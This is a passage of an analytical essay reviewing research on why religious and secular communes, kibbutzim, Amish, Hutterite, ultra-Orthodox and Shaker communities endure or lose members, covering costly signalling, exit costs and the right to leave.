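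*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) argued that rational people could be better off in a religious group with costly requirements. It treated the group as a club in which each member benefits from the others' effort, as a singer enjoys a hymn more when the people beside her know it. In its model, costly requirements screen out the uncommitted, because someone who only wants free meals won't give up alcohol and marriage to get them. The requirements also make outside activities less attractive. A man with an Anabaptist beard and a plain black jacket will probably enjoy a nightclub less, which gives him more reason to go to choir practice instead.

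Iannaccone's own evidence came from surveys of Americans between 1986 and 1990. Members of stricter churches went to services more, gave more money and prayed more often, even after he allowed for demographic differences. But people who enjoy sacrifice may simply pick strict churches. To rule this out, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the idea in a laboratory, without any religion. Four players each got ten tokens. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it, while a token given to the group paid 0.40 to every player, including the giver. Each player therefore earned

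tokens kept + 0.40 × all tokens given by the four players

Each player earns 16 if everyone gives everything and 10 if nobody gives anything. But if one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player earns 22 and the others earn 12 each.

In another version, players chose a lower value for the tokens they kept, between 0.55 and 0.95. The experimenters grouped people who made similar choices and applied the average choice to the whole group. Nobody received the value that was lost. At 0.55, a player whose three partners give everything earns 17.5 by keeping everything and 16 by giving everything. The gain from free riding is therefore 1.5, compared with 6 when kept tokens hold their full value.

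Free riders mostly avoided the groups that required large sacrifices, and the people who joined those groups gave more. Their members could expect to gain on average, but also ran a greater risk of ending up worse off. So a sacrifice can reduce free riding without shared faith, at least among strangers who play a few rounds for money.

In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) tested how large the sacrifice should be in an experiment with 372 Czech students. The students first played a similar game, which the researchers used to sort them into cooperators, selfish players and "tempted" players, who cooperated unless cheating paid well. Each student then chose between two groups. Members of one group threw away part of their money before each of five rounds to show that they meant to contribute, and members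 of the other did not. The sacrifice was 15% for some students and 2.5% for others. The table gives the estimated chance that each type of player chose the group that made the sacrifice.

| Type of player | Sacrifice of 15% | Sacrifice of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted players | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish players | 32% | 61% |

The larger sacrifice kept out most of the selfish players, but it also kept out more than 40% of the cooperators. The sample was too small to be sure that the larger sacrifice sorted people better than the small one. Students who accepted the larger sacrifice gave a larger share of their remaining money to the common pot, but they earned no more than students who had sacrificed nothing. The group that sacrificed 2.5% earned the most.

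Lang and colleagues suggest that a demanding requirement might work better if members had to meet it only once, as in an initiation. They also mention a survey of sixty small-scale societies in which those that fought more wars had costlier rituals. If a single coward can get everyone killed, it may be worth losing some good recruits to keep him out, whereas a farming commune can probably tolerate a few more members whose commitment is doubtful.

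### The nineteenth-century communes

In *Commitment and Social Organization*, the sociologist Kanter (1968) looked for what long-lived communes had in common. She distinguished three kinds of commitment that a commune needs from its members and found two processes behind each, one that detaches people from other options and one that attaches them to the group.

| What the commune needs | Detaching people from other options | Attaching them to the group |
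|---|---|---|
| Members who stay | Sacrifice, such as going without alcohol or sex | Investment, such as handing over property |
| Members who care about one another | Renunciation of ties outside the group | Communion, through shared work, meals and ritual |
| Members who accept the group's authority | Mortification, such as confessing faults to the others | Transcendence, a sense of belonging to something greater |

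Kanter's 1972 book on thirty nineteenth-century American communes counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and found that the successful ones used more of these practices. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig 2019) lists four objections by the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson. Kanter didn't ask whether communes adopted the practices in order to build commitment. She gave every practice equal weight, and counted a commune as celibate even if it had been celibate for only part of its history. She also compared communes that lasted 25 years with those that didn't, without testing whether communes with more practices generally lasted longer.

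A more basic problem was that every commune in her sample that lasted 25 years was religious, as Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) note in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (this Bader is a sociologist, not the philosopher who wrote about Nozick). Religious communes also lasted longer in other historical samples. Among 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

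The sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988 and found two separate routes to commitment. One was a common ethnic background, and the other was a shared belief in otherworldly powers, with rituals directed towards them. Many of the famous long-lived communes began as sects of European migrants, who shared a language and a faith and perhaps had nowhere else nearby where they would have felt at home. Rubin and colleagues suspect that isolation in a new country partly explains why these communes lasted. The Hutterites, who still speak a German dialect on the North American prairie, fit both of Hall's routes, so they are a poor example of what rules alone can do.

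### What Sosis and Bressler found

The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied these communes using costly signalling, a theory from biology and economics. The theory holds that people can show commitment by making sacrifices that an uncommitted person would not find worthwhile. A commune has better grounds for trusting a newcomer with its money if she gives up meat, jewellery and letters from home than if she only says she believes in sharing.

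A colony offers lifelong food, housing and care, which gives outsiders a reason to fake commitment and join. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, Sosis (2003) argued that more of them don't because committed people find the rituals less burdensome than free riders do. Long sermons are a normal part of the week for someone who grew up with them, but an outsider who joined for the food and housing would find them hard to sit through. In the Czech experiment, 30% of selfish players who faced the large sacrifice called it wasteful when they explained their choice, compared with 14% of cooperators. This fits Sosis's explanation, though the students had not been raised to give up money in this way.

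In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They searched historical sources for 22 possible requirements, including rules about alcohol, clothing, property and contact with outsiders, and counted how many each commune imposed.

| | Religious communes | Secular communes |
|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 30 | 53 |
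| Average number of requirements | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Average life | 35.6 years | 7.7 years |

Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer. Sosis and Bressler's regression estimates a commune's risk of dissolving in any one year. The last column below extends that risk over Kanter's 25 years, assuming it stayed constant.

| Commune | Risk of dissolving in a year | Chance of lasting 25 years |
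|---|---|---|
| Religious, 2 requirements | 6.1% | 21% |
| Religious, 10 requirements | 2.0% | 60% |
| Secular, 3 requirements | 9.9% | 7% |

Each further requirement multiplies a religious commune's yearly risk by about 0.87, since 6.1% × 0.87⁸ = 2.0%. A religious commune with three requirements would then have a yearly risk of about 5.3%, little more than half that of a secular commune with the same number. So religious communes had some advantage besides having more rules.

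Secular communes with more requirements did not last longer than those with fewer. The simplest form of the theory can't easily explain this, because giving up coffee is as hard for an atheist as for a believer and so ought to screen out free riders just as well. One explanation comes from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who argued that a religious commune can put off its main rewards until after death. Members of a secular commune expect their sacrifices to improve life on earth, and they can see whether this happens. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that committed worshippers rated the cost of a painful ritual as high but saw greater benefits in it, above all supernatural ones. This also suggests a change to Sosis's account, because these worshippers seem to accept the cost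 for the sake of the benefits rather than feel it less.

Another result is a bigger problem for the theory. If costly requirements work by making people cooperate, strict communes should be less likely to end in quarrels or bankruptcy. But Sosis and Bressler found that the number of requirements didn't predict whether a commune collapsed from an internal dispute or from economic failure. The recorded causes may be unreliable, since a commune that is running out of money will usually be quarrelling as well. Or the rules may have lengthened a commune's life for reasons that had little to do with cooperation.

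The numbers also have weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't cure:

- Cause and effect may run the other way. A commune that survives for decades has more time to add rules, and members of a secure community may accept demands that would break up a new one.
- Sosis and Bressler had to treat a missing record as a missing rule. A commune that lasted fifty years probably left more diaries and constitutions than one that lasted two, so it would appear stricter even if both had the same rules.
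- Every requirement counts as one. Giving up coffee and giving up sex are equally costly on this scale.

The second problem could by itself create a link between a commune's rules and how long it lasted. It should then have created the same link among secular communes, but it didn't. This is only modestly reassuring, because most secular communes ended so soon that few can have left extensive archives.

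### Modern communes

Bader and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had compared religious and secular communes without allowing for other differences between them. They took 454 American communes from a 1995 directory in which communities list themselves, and checked which ones still existed in 2000. When a commune was no longer in the directory, they searched newsletters and telephone listings, then wrote to its last address. They found that 85 (19%) had disbanded. One had lost its land when the owner sold it, and a New Age farm in Colorado blamed "too much transient energy" and poor leadership.

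In a simple comparison, 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the others survived the five years. Bader and colleagues then ran a regression that included nine characteristics at once, using the 233 communes with complete data. The table gives odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for survival | Statistically significant? |
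|---|---|---|
| Commune owns its land | 2.54 | Yes |
| Size, per unit of log population | 1.60 | Yes |
| Age, per extra year | 1.08 | Yes |
| Religious path | 1.48 | No |

Doubling a commune's membership raises its odds of survival by about 39%. The regression uses the natural logarithm of the population, so the odds rise by 60% when the population grows about 2.7 times. The paper mistakenly says that a commune becomes 60% more likely to survive with every 1% more members. Size is still a useful advantage in a sample where half the communes had fifteen members or fewer, because a commune of ten loses a fifth of its workers when two people leave.

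Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival and that earlier studies almost always got this wrong. The first claim is too strong for the evidence, and the second doesn't follow. The estimate for religion is positive and fairly large. If the 233 communes failed at the same rate as the full sample, the regression estimates the effects of nine characteristics from only about 44 failures, so it could easily miss a real effect. Controlling for age is also a problem, because a commune's age is how long it has already survived. If religion had helped some communes get through the 1970s and 1980s, part of that effect would be attributed to their age.

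The samples differ too. The directory didn't include Hutterite colonies or traditional monasteries, and Bader and colleagues removed three entries with implausible membership figures, including a Hutterite group that claimed 40,000 members. The strictest and longest-lasting religious communities were therefore mostly absent. The remaining sample included many small, loosely organised groups, for which "religious" could mean little more than a stated spiritual path. Income-sharing and joining fees had no significant effect either, but the directory had no information on celibacy, dress or food bans. These results count against the idea that a religious label is enough to help a commune last, but they leave open whether a demanding religion helps one survive for a century.

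The finding about land is encouraging for secular communes, since a group can buy land without sharing a religion. Only 37% of the religious communes owned theirs, compared with nearly 58% of the others. Ownership may partly be a sign of wealth or good management, but it also matters directly, as the commune that folded when its landlord sold the property shows. The colony could lose ownership of its land in the dispute over a valley that developers want for data centres.

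Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 existing communities about how satisfied members were with the way their community made decisions. Satisfaction was no higher in communities with more requirements for membership, but it was about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale in those whose members had equal power in decisions. This doesn't refute Kanter, because a community can have satisfied members and still be short-lived, and the survey couldn't include any that had already collapsed. One representative also usually answered for the whole community. The practices Kanter described had become rare by then. Only a handful of the communities asked members to sign over all their property or give up alcohol, so a modern founder who wanted to copy the strict communes of the nineteenth century would have few existing examples to learn from.

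### Daily prayer on the kibbutz

Researchers can study cooperation itself more closely in kibbutzim, because religious and secular ones live in much the same way. In the early 2000s, Israel had about 270 kibbutzim, 16 of them religious, with some 124,000 members in total. For *Does It Pay To Pray?* (2003), Ruffle and Sosis had members play a game for money in which two people drew on a common pot, much as they draw on the kibbutz's water and electricity. Each player knew the other belonged to the same kibbutz but not who the other was.

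Religious men cooperated more than religious women and more than secular members of either sex. The difference came from the men who went to synagogue every day. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women. In Orthodox Judaism, the duty to pray together falls mainly on men. Since the women presumably shared the men's beliefs, the pattern suggests that public ritual mattered more than belief.

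Screening can't easily explain this, because all these men had already joined a demanding community and stayed in it. Signalling can explain it, since a man who turns up every morning shows his neighbours how committed he is. Praying side by side may also make people fonder of one another. Or men who never miss a prayer may already be more likely to turn off the heater. Ruffle and Sosis couldn't assign men to daily prayer at random, and the later journal version of *Does It Pay To Pray?* allows for either selection or a causal effect.

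Secular members also cooperated more than city residents who played the same game. But that advantage disappeared on kibbutzim that had privatised and given up their socialist ideals. So a secular community can sustain a good deal of cooperation, at least while its members keep sharing. The game measured only how people treated a fellow member on one occasion, not who left when the kibbutzim ran into debt.

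Researchers elsewhere have found similar links between ritual and help. Lang and colleagues describe work by the anthropologist Eleanor Power in two South Indian villages, where people who worshipped regularly gave more help and were asked for it more often. Regular, modest acts of worship did more for a person's reputation than rare and spectacular ones, which neighbours sometimes took for showing off. *Religious parents receive more alloparental aid in rural Bangladesh* (2025) found that religious parents got more help with their children from fellow believers, though mothers and fathers got it through different kinds of religious practice. Such help gives parents a practical reason to stay in the group.

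Making membership in a community more valuable can lead the community to demand more of its members. Ruffle and Sosis describe a study by the economist Eli Berman of Israel's ultra-Orthodox communities, which support their members through charity and mutual aid. Government subsidies and draft deferments made membership more valuable, which also made it more attractive to free riders. Berman argued that the communities responded by demanding larger sacrifices, which used up most of the benefit. Men studied in religious schools instead of taking jobs until the age of 40 on average, far longer than ultra-Orthodox men in other countries. A state that subsidized a small culture to help it could therefore make it stricter. It is unclear, though, whether costly signals would still work once AI had changed the value of jobs.

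### How large a community can get

Even if larger communes survive better, recruiting as many people as possible has a drawback, because people in a group of five hundred can't all know who skipped their work. *The fractal structure of communities of practice* reports that Robin Dunbar and Sosis studied the sizes of historical and modern utopian communities, and the sizes at which they split, and found that 50, 150 and 500 came up more often than other numbers.

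Dunbar's explanation is that the human brain can keep track of only about 150 stable relationships, a figure he extrapolated from the brains and group sizes of other primates. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* objects that many later analyses found no significant link between the two, and without such a link nobody can calculate a human limit this way. Communities may still split at certain sizes for other reasons.

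Hutterite colonies divide on purpose, usually before they reach two hundred people, so the colonies of four hundred in earlier examples are larger than most real ones. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* draws on 297 observations of colony sizes at and after such splits. The strain in larger colonies might come from the number of people each member has to know or from the number who have to agree on a decision. Only baptised married men take part in Hutterite decisions, through several nested levels, so far fewer people have to agree than live in the colony. Splitting lets the culture keep growing while each colony stays small. Each split also requires a second farm, so land is as important to the Hutterites as it was to the communes in Bader's sample.

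Religion may matter more as a community grows. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* cites ethnographic studies in which more formal religions began to appear in communities of about 400 people. Smaller settlements managed conflict through feasts, dancing, marriage ties and men's clubs. If that is right, a directory full of fifteen-member communes is unlikely to show the benefits of religion, because groups that small can settle most of their quarrels informally.

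### Children who never applied

Screening can't explain much about the Hutterites, because nearly all of them were born in a colony. A dress code can deter lazy outsiders from joining, but almost none try to, and the colony's own lazy teenagers already live there. Costly requirements must therefore help such a community mainly in some other way.

Costly requirements may help a community last by persuading its children. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) compares signalling with a theory that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009. Henrich thought that people learn beliefs from those around them but distrust mere words, so they pay attention to "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that would make little sense if the person didn't hold the belief. When a churchgoer puts money in the collection box, signalling theory predicts that his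 neighbours will trust him more. On Henrich's theory, his daughter sees him give away money the family could use and concludes that he believes in heaven, which makes her more likely to believe in it too. If she does, giving will seem sensible to her.

This would help explain why sacrifices worked better in religious communes, since sacrifices make an invisible reward more believable. It also bears directly on whether a culture passes on its values, which signalling theory hardly addresses. But Brusse and colleagues find that both theories fit the existing data reasonably well and that almost nobody has tested them against each other. One exception is a field study of religious leaders in Indonesia who followed strict prohibitions, and its results were consistent with both theories.

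Brusse and colleagues also point out that a signal can be honest without burdening the sender. A gang tattoo does little harm to a member who never leaves, but it may get him killed if he tries to join a rival gang. A commune's rule that it keeps the property of anyone who leaves works similarly. A woman who is sure she will stay for life loses little by handing over her house, so her willingness to do it is good evidence of her commitment. If she has changed her mind ten years later, the same rule may be the only thing keeping her there. Sosis and Bressler's count of requirements can't separate signs of commitment from barriers to leaving, so strict communes may have lasted longer partly because some members could no longer afford to leave.

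## Who leaves a community, and what keeps the rest

When a commune keeps the property of anyone who leaves, it puts the most pressure on members who would otherwise go. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why it matters who those members are. Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, so if leaving is easy, people may go without complaining, and the community never learns what was wrong. But if leaving is impossible, the leaders can ignore complaints.

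Hirschman also noticed that the people who leave first are often those who care most about quality. When a state school gets worse, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may be the first to move their children to a private one. Loyalty delays their departure and gives complaints time to work.

A commune that shares its income also risks losing the members whose work supports everybody else, because they could earn the most elsewhere.

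### Five members and a shared income

Suppose a commune has five members, who produce 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 a year. They share the total equally, so each gets 100. They also benefit from the commune's common wealth, such as its houses and swimming pool. People who leave earn what they produce but lose that benefit, so a member who cares only about income will leave if

own output > equal share + benefit from common wealth

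If the benefit is worth 25 to each member, this happens:

| Members left | Equal share | Value of staying | What the top producer could earn outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 125 | 140 | Leaves |
| 4 | 90 | 115 | 120 | Leaves |
| 3 | 80 | 105 | 100 | Stays |

The member who produces 120 would have stayed if the top producer had, because staying would still have been worth 125. The top producer's departure cut everyone's share by 10, which lowered the value of staying to 115, so this member left too. The three remaining members get 80 each instead of 100, although they work as hard as before.

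If the benefit is worth 45, staying is worth 145 and nobody leaves. The break-even point is 40, the top producer's output minus the average. At 35, only the top producer leaves, and at 15, only two members remain.

The example assumes that the benefit per person stays the same however many people leave. In practice, the houses and the pool are still there after someone leaves, so each remaining member may get more. If the five had shared a total benefit of 125, the remaining four would get 31.25 each, and the member who produces 120 would stay. A debt has the opposite effect, because fewer people are left to repay it.

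The commune could also give up some equality. With a benefit of 25, it could pay the top producer 115, which makes staying exactly as good as leaving, and split the other 385 equally among the remaining four, giving them 96.25 each. All five would stay. The least productive member would be better off than under equal sharing, which leaves her with 80 after the two departures.

### Who left the kibbutzim

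Traditional kibbutzim are a good place to look for this pattern. Members could leave when they liked, but they didn't own their houses and gave up their share of the common property if they left.

In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004), the economist Ran Abramitzky used Israel's 1983 and 1995 censuses to study who left kibbutzim. One household in five answered a long questionnaire in each census, and the statistics bureau linked the records of the people who answered both, about 4% of the population. Of the 3,768 people in the linked records who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, 986 (26%) had left by 1995. Abramitzky studied the 1,655 who were aged 15 to 54 and for whom he had enough information, including 397 who left.

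Of those who left their kibbutz, 54% had finished high school, compared with 48% of those who stayed. Among leavers, 13% had low-skilled jobs, compared with 23% of stayers. The average chance of leaving was about 20%, and Abramitzky estimated that finishing high school raised it by about ten percentage points, after allowing for other differences. A managerial or academic job raised it by nine points, and a low-skilled job lowered it by nine. Each extra family member lowered the chance of leaving by two points, probably because the whole kibbutz shared the cost of raising children.

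Earlier researchers had mostly found no such pattern. One team followed a high-school class for seven years and saw no difference between leavers and stayers in test scores, education or jobs. Abramitzky had a larger and more representative sample, but it covers only twelve years, including the worst crisis in the kibbutzim's history. Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, advises caution in applying the results to the whole century.

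How well the leavers did afterwards is less clear. In the 2004 draft, their average wages were no different from those of other Israeli Jews. Leavers in low-skilled jobs earned 15.4% more than similar workers, while those in high-skilled jobs earned 16.7% less. The published article, *The effect of redistribution on migration* (Abramitzky, 2009), reports that leavers earned more than similar people who had always lived in the city. Either way, the people who left the kibbutzim had more education and skill than those who stayed.

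The kibbutzim also had trouble replacing the people who left. Equal sharing attracts people who earn little, so the kibbutzim screened applicants. They asked for at least twelve years of education and a useful occupation, and had a handwriting analyst examine each applicant's CV. But they made little use of information about wages, and people who later joined a kibbutz had earned less than others of the same age, education and occupation. This finding is less secure than the one about leavers because it rests on only 67 entrants.

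### A debt crisis that struck unequally

The census records don't include which kibbutz each person lived on, so they can't be used to test whether common wealth kept people from leaving. Abramitzky used the debt crisis to test this instead.

From the late 1970s the kibbutzim borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge members' homes so that children could live with their parents instead of in separate children's houses. Inflation, which reached 400% in 1984, made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation, but interest rates stayed high and lenders now adjusted the loans for rising prices. The kibbutz movements were left owing more than five billion dollars. All kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but after 1989 that guarantee ended and each had to live on its own wealth.

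Two kibbutzim with the same principles could now differ greatly in wealth because one had taken out its loans at a worse time. This helps researchers separate the effect of wealth from that of things that normally accompany it, such as good management. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) compared 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total. While they all still shared equally, the wealthier ones lost fewer people. Each extra point of credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after controlling for differences such as size and age. The share of members who voted for socialist parties made no difference to the exit rate.

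In the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work. The table shows how the chances of two outcomes differed between an average kibbutz and one that scored one standard deviation higher on wealth or on socialist ideology. Abramitzky measured ideology by votes for socialist parties, the fall in those votes over twenty years, and whether the kibbutz belonged to the more socialist of the two main movements.

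| What was higher | Chance of keeping full equal sharing | Chance of choosing the least equal system |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 13.6% → 25.8% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| Ideology | 12.1% → 19.2% | 57.6% → 43.7% |

Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone explains 14% of the variation in equality, ideology alone 6%, and both together 17%. I am wary of this ranking.

When he looked only at whether a kibbutz kept full equal sharing, a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the chance from 12.1% to 23.8%, and the same increase in ideology raised it to 23.4%. Votes, the measure of ideology, are also a crude guide to how strongly people believe in sharing their pay, and crude measurement usually makes a cause look weaker than it is.

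Wealth was not entirely a matter of luck, either. Some kibbutzim had expanded their factories recklessly, and some may have had poor credit ratings because their most capable members had already left. In that case, departures would have caused poverty as well as resulted from it.

By 2003, only 39 of the 268 kibbutzim were still completely egalitarian. Most of the others mixed shared income with individual pay, much like the commune that pays its top producer 115. Abramitzky cites early reports that such reforms helped keep members. The reformed kibbutzim have survived as villages, but many gave up the equal sharing that had set them apart.

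### Insurance or defence

Equal sharing can drive away the most productive people, but Abramitzky argues that the founders adopted it as a form of insurance. They were young, had similar prospects and didn't know who would fall ill or turn out to be a poor worker. In the early days, malaria could keep half the workforce in bed. Someone who doesn't know whether she will produce 60 or 140 may well prefer a guaranteed 100.

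The difficulty comes later, when she finds out that she produces 140. In Abramitzky's model, people therefore hand over their property before they know how productive they will be, and they can't take it back. Equal sharing then keeps everyone if

common wealth per member ≥ a high producer's output − average output

This is the same condition as the break-even point of 40 in the example. If common wealth is lower, the group does best by giving high producers what they could earn outside and dividing the rest among the others. On this account, the exit cost serves the members' own interests, at least as they saw them when they joined. People born on a kibbutz never chose to join, and whether such costs are just is a separate question.

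In *Collective Defense by Common Property Arrangements*, Diao (2020) finds the insurance account unconvincing. Equal sharing continued long after the state and private companies could insure people against many of the same risks. Kibbutz members also rotated through jobs and had similar skills, so a setback in one line of work could hurt many of them at once. Most of Israel's farming villages were moshavim, whose members owned their farms individually and didn't share their income.

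Diao thinks equal sharing lasted because it helped kibbutzim defend themselves. Guard duty tempts people to free ride. A farmer who keeps his own harvest will protect his own barn first, but if the village shares everything, he has as much reason to protect the other barns. Before Israel's independence in 1948, the Jewish authorities tended to put kibbutzim on high ground, near the proposed borders and along likely invasion routes. That pattern weakened once Israel had a regular army, and disappeared after the peace treaty with Egypt in 1979. Diao also finds that between 1986 and 2014, kibbutzim were more likely to give up equal sharing when fewer Israelis died in attacks nearby.

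The locations are good evidence that planners thought kibbutzim could hold dangerous places, but they don't show that equal sharing was the reason. The planners may just have wanted young, committed settlers without families. The evidence on attacks addresses the reforms more directly. Diao used rainfall at nearby refugee camps to predict attacks, in order to separate their effect from other influences. But rain near a kibbutz can also affect its harvest, and so its wealth. The method works only if that effect is small or the analysis allows for it.

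Both explanations can be right. People may have shared their income because they feared both malaria and raids, and stopped as life became safer. Nye (2020), in *The Limits of the Commune*, also stresses the unusual circumstances of Israel's founding, the settlers' ideological commitment, and sensible rules about behaviour and entry. A commune founded in a rich, peaceful country would lack many of these advantages.

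### Groups that grow despite departures

Kibbutzim needed their most productive members because their earnings supported the rest. A group whose families earn their own living can survive losing more people, especially if it has many children.

The Amish are the clearest case. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up 32% from 2017. They have five or more children per family on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders join. The number of people in the next generation for each person in this one is roughly

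children per couple × share who stay ÷ 2

For the Amish this gives 5 × 0.85 ÷ 2, or a little over 2. The formula ignores early deaths and people who never marry, but it implies that the Amish, with five children per couple, could lose 60% of their young people and still replace themselves. A group with two children per couple would have to keep all of them or find recruits.

Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. At the average growth rate in its figures since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years, and at the latest year's rate, when the population grew by 10,245 people, it would take 28. One year's estimate isn't much evidence of a slowdown, though, particularly as the number of congregations rose by 5.5% that year.

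The Hutterites grew even faster. In a 1953 study, Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer traced their growth from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, doubling about every sixteen years, almost entirely through births. Estimates today are usually around 50,000, which implies much slower growth since 1950, as families have become smaller. People who leave a colony, like those who left a kibbutz, generally have no claim to a share of its property. Most Hutterites also have parents and siblings in a colony, so they would lose more than property by leaving.

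Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews show what can happen when a strict minority keeps growing, though they are too numerous to count as a small culture. They make up 13.9% of Israel's population but only 10.5% of its eligible voters, according to The Yeshiva World's *ELECTION DEMOGRAPHICS*, because so many of them are children. *More young Israeli Jews are leaving the Charedim than previously thought* (Swan, 2026) reports that over 15% of men and about 12% of women raised in the community no longer identify with it by age 30, more than researchers used to think. Walla's *אחוזי עזיבת החברה החרדית נרחבת משצפינו*, an Israeli news report on the new estimates, gives the figure for men as 15.3% and reports that leaving has become more common.

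These rates are similar to the Amish one but measure different things. The Amish figure counts young people who join the church, including any who later leave. The Israeli figures depend on how people describe themselves at a certain age.

According to Braude, ultra-Orthodox society and the traditional kibbutz each have a shared ideology, mutual aid, strong social pressure and barriers to leaving, and both give people little reason to learn skills that outside employers want. Lacking those skills can keep people in without anyone threatening them. NEWSru.co.il's *Опубликованы актуальные данные о положении ультраортодоксального сектора* (2026) reports that 29% of ultra-Orthodox households pay income tax, compared with 64% of other Jewish households, which suggests that many ultra-Orthodox households have low earnings. A man who leaves at 25 may find that his education is worth little to employers.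 The Jerusalem Post's *Former haredim an overlooked group in IDF draft debate, report finds* describes research by the Israeli organisation Out for Change, which found that people who had left were underrepresented in the workforce.

The same research found that 71% of men in their twenties who came from ultra-Orthodox homes and had served in the army no longer called themselves ultra-Orthodox. Military service may draw men away by giving them new friends and skills. But men who have already decided to leave are also more likely to enlist, so we can't tell from this figure how many left because of the army.

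### The Shakers

The Shakers are a Christian movement whose members own everything in common and don't marry or have children. By the standards of research on communes they are a great success, since they have lasted more than two centuries in America with some of the most demanding rules of any group. They have also almost died out. When Sister June Carpenter died in Maine in November 2026, aged 88, she was one of three remaining Shakers (Enking, 2026, *One of three remaining Shakers has died*).

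The Shakers were celibate, but they grew at first by finding converts and taking in orphans and apprentices. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) gives their numbers as 1,373 in 1800 and 3,842 in 1850, when they had 21 communities from Maine to Kentucky. Celibacy made them depend on a steady supply of newcomers, and after 1850 new members no longer made up for deaths and departures.

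Coşgel summarises the economist John Murray's research on what went wrong for the Shakers. At New Lebanon, a large Shaker community in New York State, new members increasingly came from big cities, and they were less likely to stay than those from farms and small towns. Membership rose when the American economy did badly, but men who joined in bad times were also less likely to stay. In two western communities, newcomers were less literate than both established members and people living nearby. The Shakers rarely turned anyone away, so they attracted some of the people that the kibbutzim's screening was supposed to keep out.

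People who grew up in the Shaker community at New Lebanon were less likely to stay than people who joined as adults, whereas the Amish keep at least 85% of their young people. One likely reason is that a young woman who joins the Amish church can marry and raise a family among people she knows, while one who stayed with the Shakers would have had to give up marriage.

The last Shakers became much more selective. According to WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025), an applicant must be single, healthy, free of debt and without dependants, and can become a full member only after five years. Michael Graham, who directs the village, asked to join some thirty years ago, but his mentor told him he didn't have the faith. He has worked there ever since. Shaker values still appeal to people, but hardly anyone lives by them in full. The Friends of the Shakers, a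 support group, has more than a thousand members who share those values but can't commit to the life.

### What staying can and can't show

These cases suggest that a community benefits when leaving is somewhat hard, but it doesn't need to be hard enough to keep everybody. Kibbutzim with little common wealth lost more people, and the most educated and skilled members were the most likely to leave. The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox lose perhaps one young person in seven and still grow quickly. Making it moderately hard to leave may therefore be enough for a group with large families, or with enough common wealth to make staying worthwhile. The Shakers had no children of their own and, after 1850, too few converts, and making it harder to leave would not have solved either problem.

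Nobody has measured exit costs in the same way across all these groups, so we can't tell how high a moderate exit cost is. The evidence also reveals little about Hirschman's other concern, that leaders stop listening when people can't leave. The kibbutzim offer a hint, because departures put pressure on them to change how they paid people. A community whose members couldn't leave might have ignored the same discontent for much longer.

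High retention is also poor evidence that people are happy. In the five-member commune with a benefit of 45, the top producer gives up 40 a year to the others and stays because leaving would make her 5 worse off. She might be proud of sharing or resent it, and the commune would keep 100% of its members either way. Real kibbutzim had low exit rates while they were prosperous, and many more people left after the crisis. Some of those who left may have become unhappy only when living standards fell, but others had probably wanted to go for years and had stayed to keep their homes.

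A better test is what happens when leaving becomes easier for reasons unrelated to life inside a strict community, such as when a charity starts offering housing and job training to anyone who leaves. If hardly anyone accepted, that would be fairly good evidence that most members wanted to be there. If a third of the young adults left within a year, the earlier retention rate would have mainly reflected their lack of anywhere else to go.

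## Whether a right to leave protects the people inside

A charity that housed and trained anyone who left a strict community would help the unhappy members, but it could harm those who stayed. If too few people remained to run its farm, the community might dissolve, and old people who had worked for decades expecting lifelong care could lose it. The elders could prevent this by making it harder to leave, but that would keep some people there against their will.

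Liberal political theorists mostly respond to this dilemma by insisting on a right to leave. On this view, a community can be as strict as it wants if members may leave whenever they like, because it rules only people who are willing to live under its rules. But theorists disagree about what the right has to include, and a weak version may protect hardly anyone.

### The argument, premise by premise

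Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, defends a version that runs roughly like this:

1. People may live with others who share their beliefs, under rules of their own.
2. Someone who is free to leave and stays accepts those rules.
3. A community's authority over people who accept it is legitimate.
4. Someone who stops accepting the rules can escape them by leaving.
5. A state with the power to correct communities would be more dangerous than the communities are.
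6. Therefore the state should leave a community alone as long as its members are free to go.

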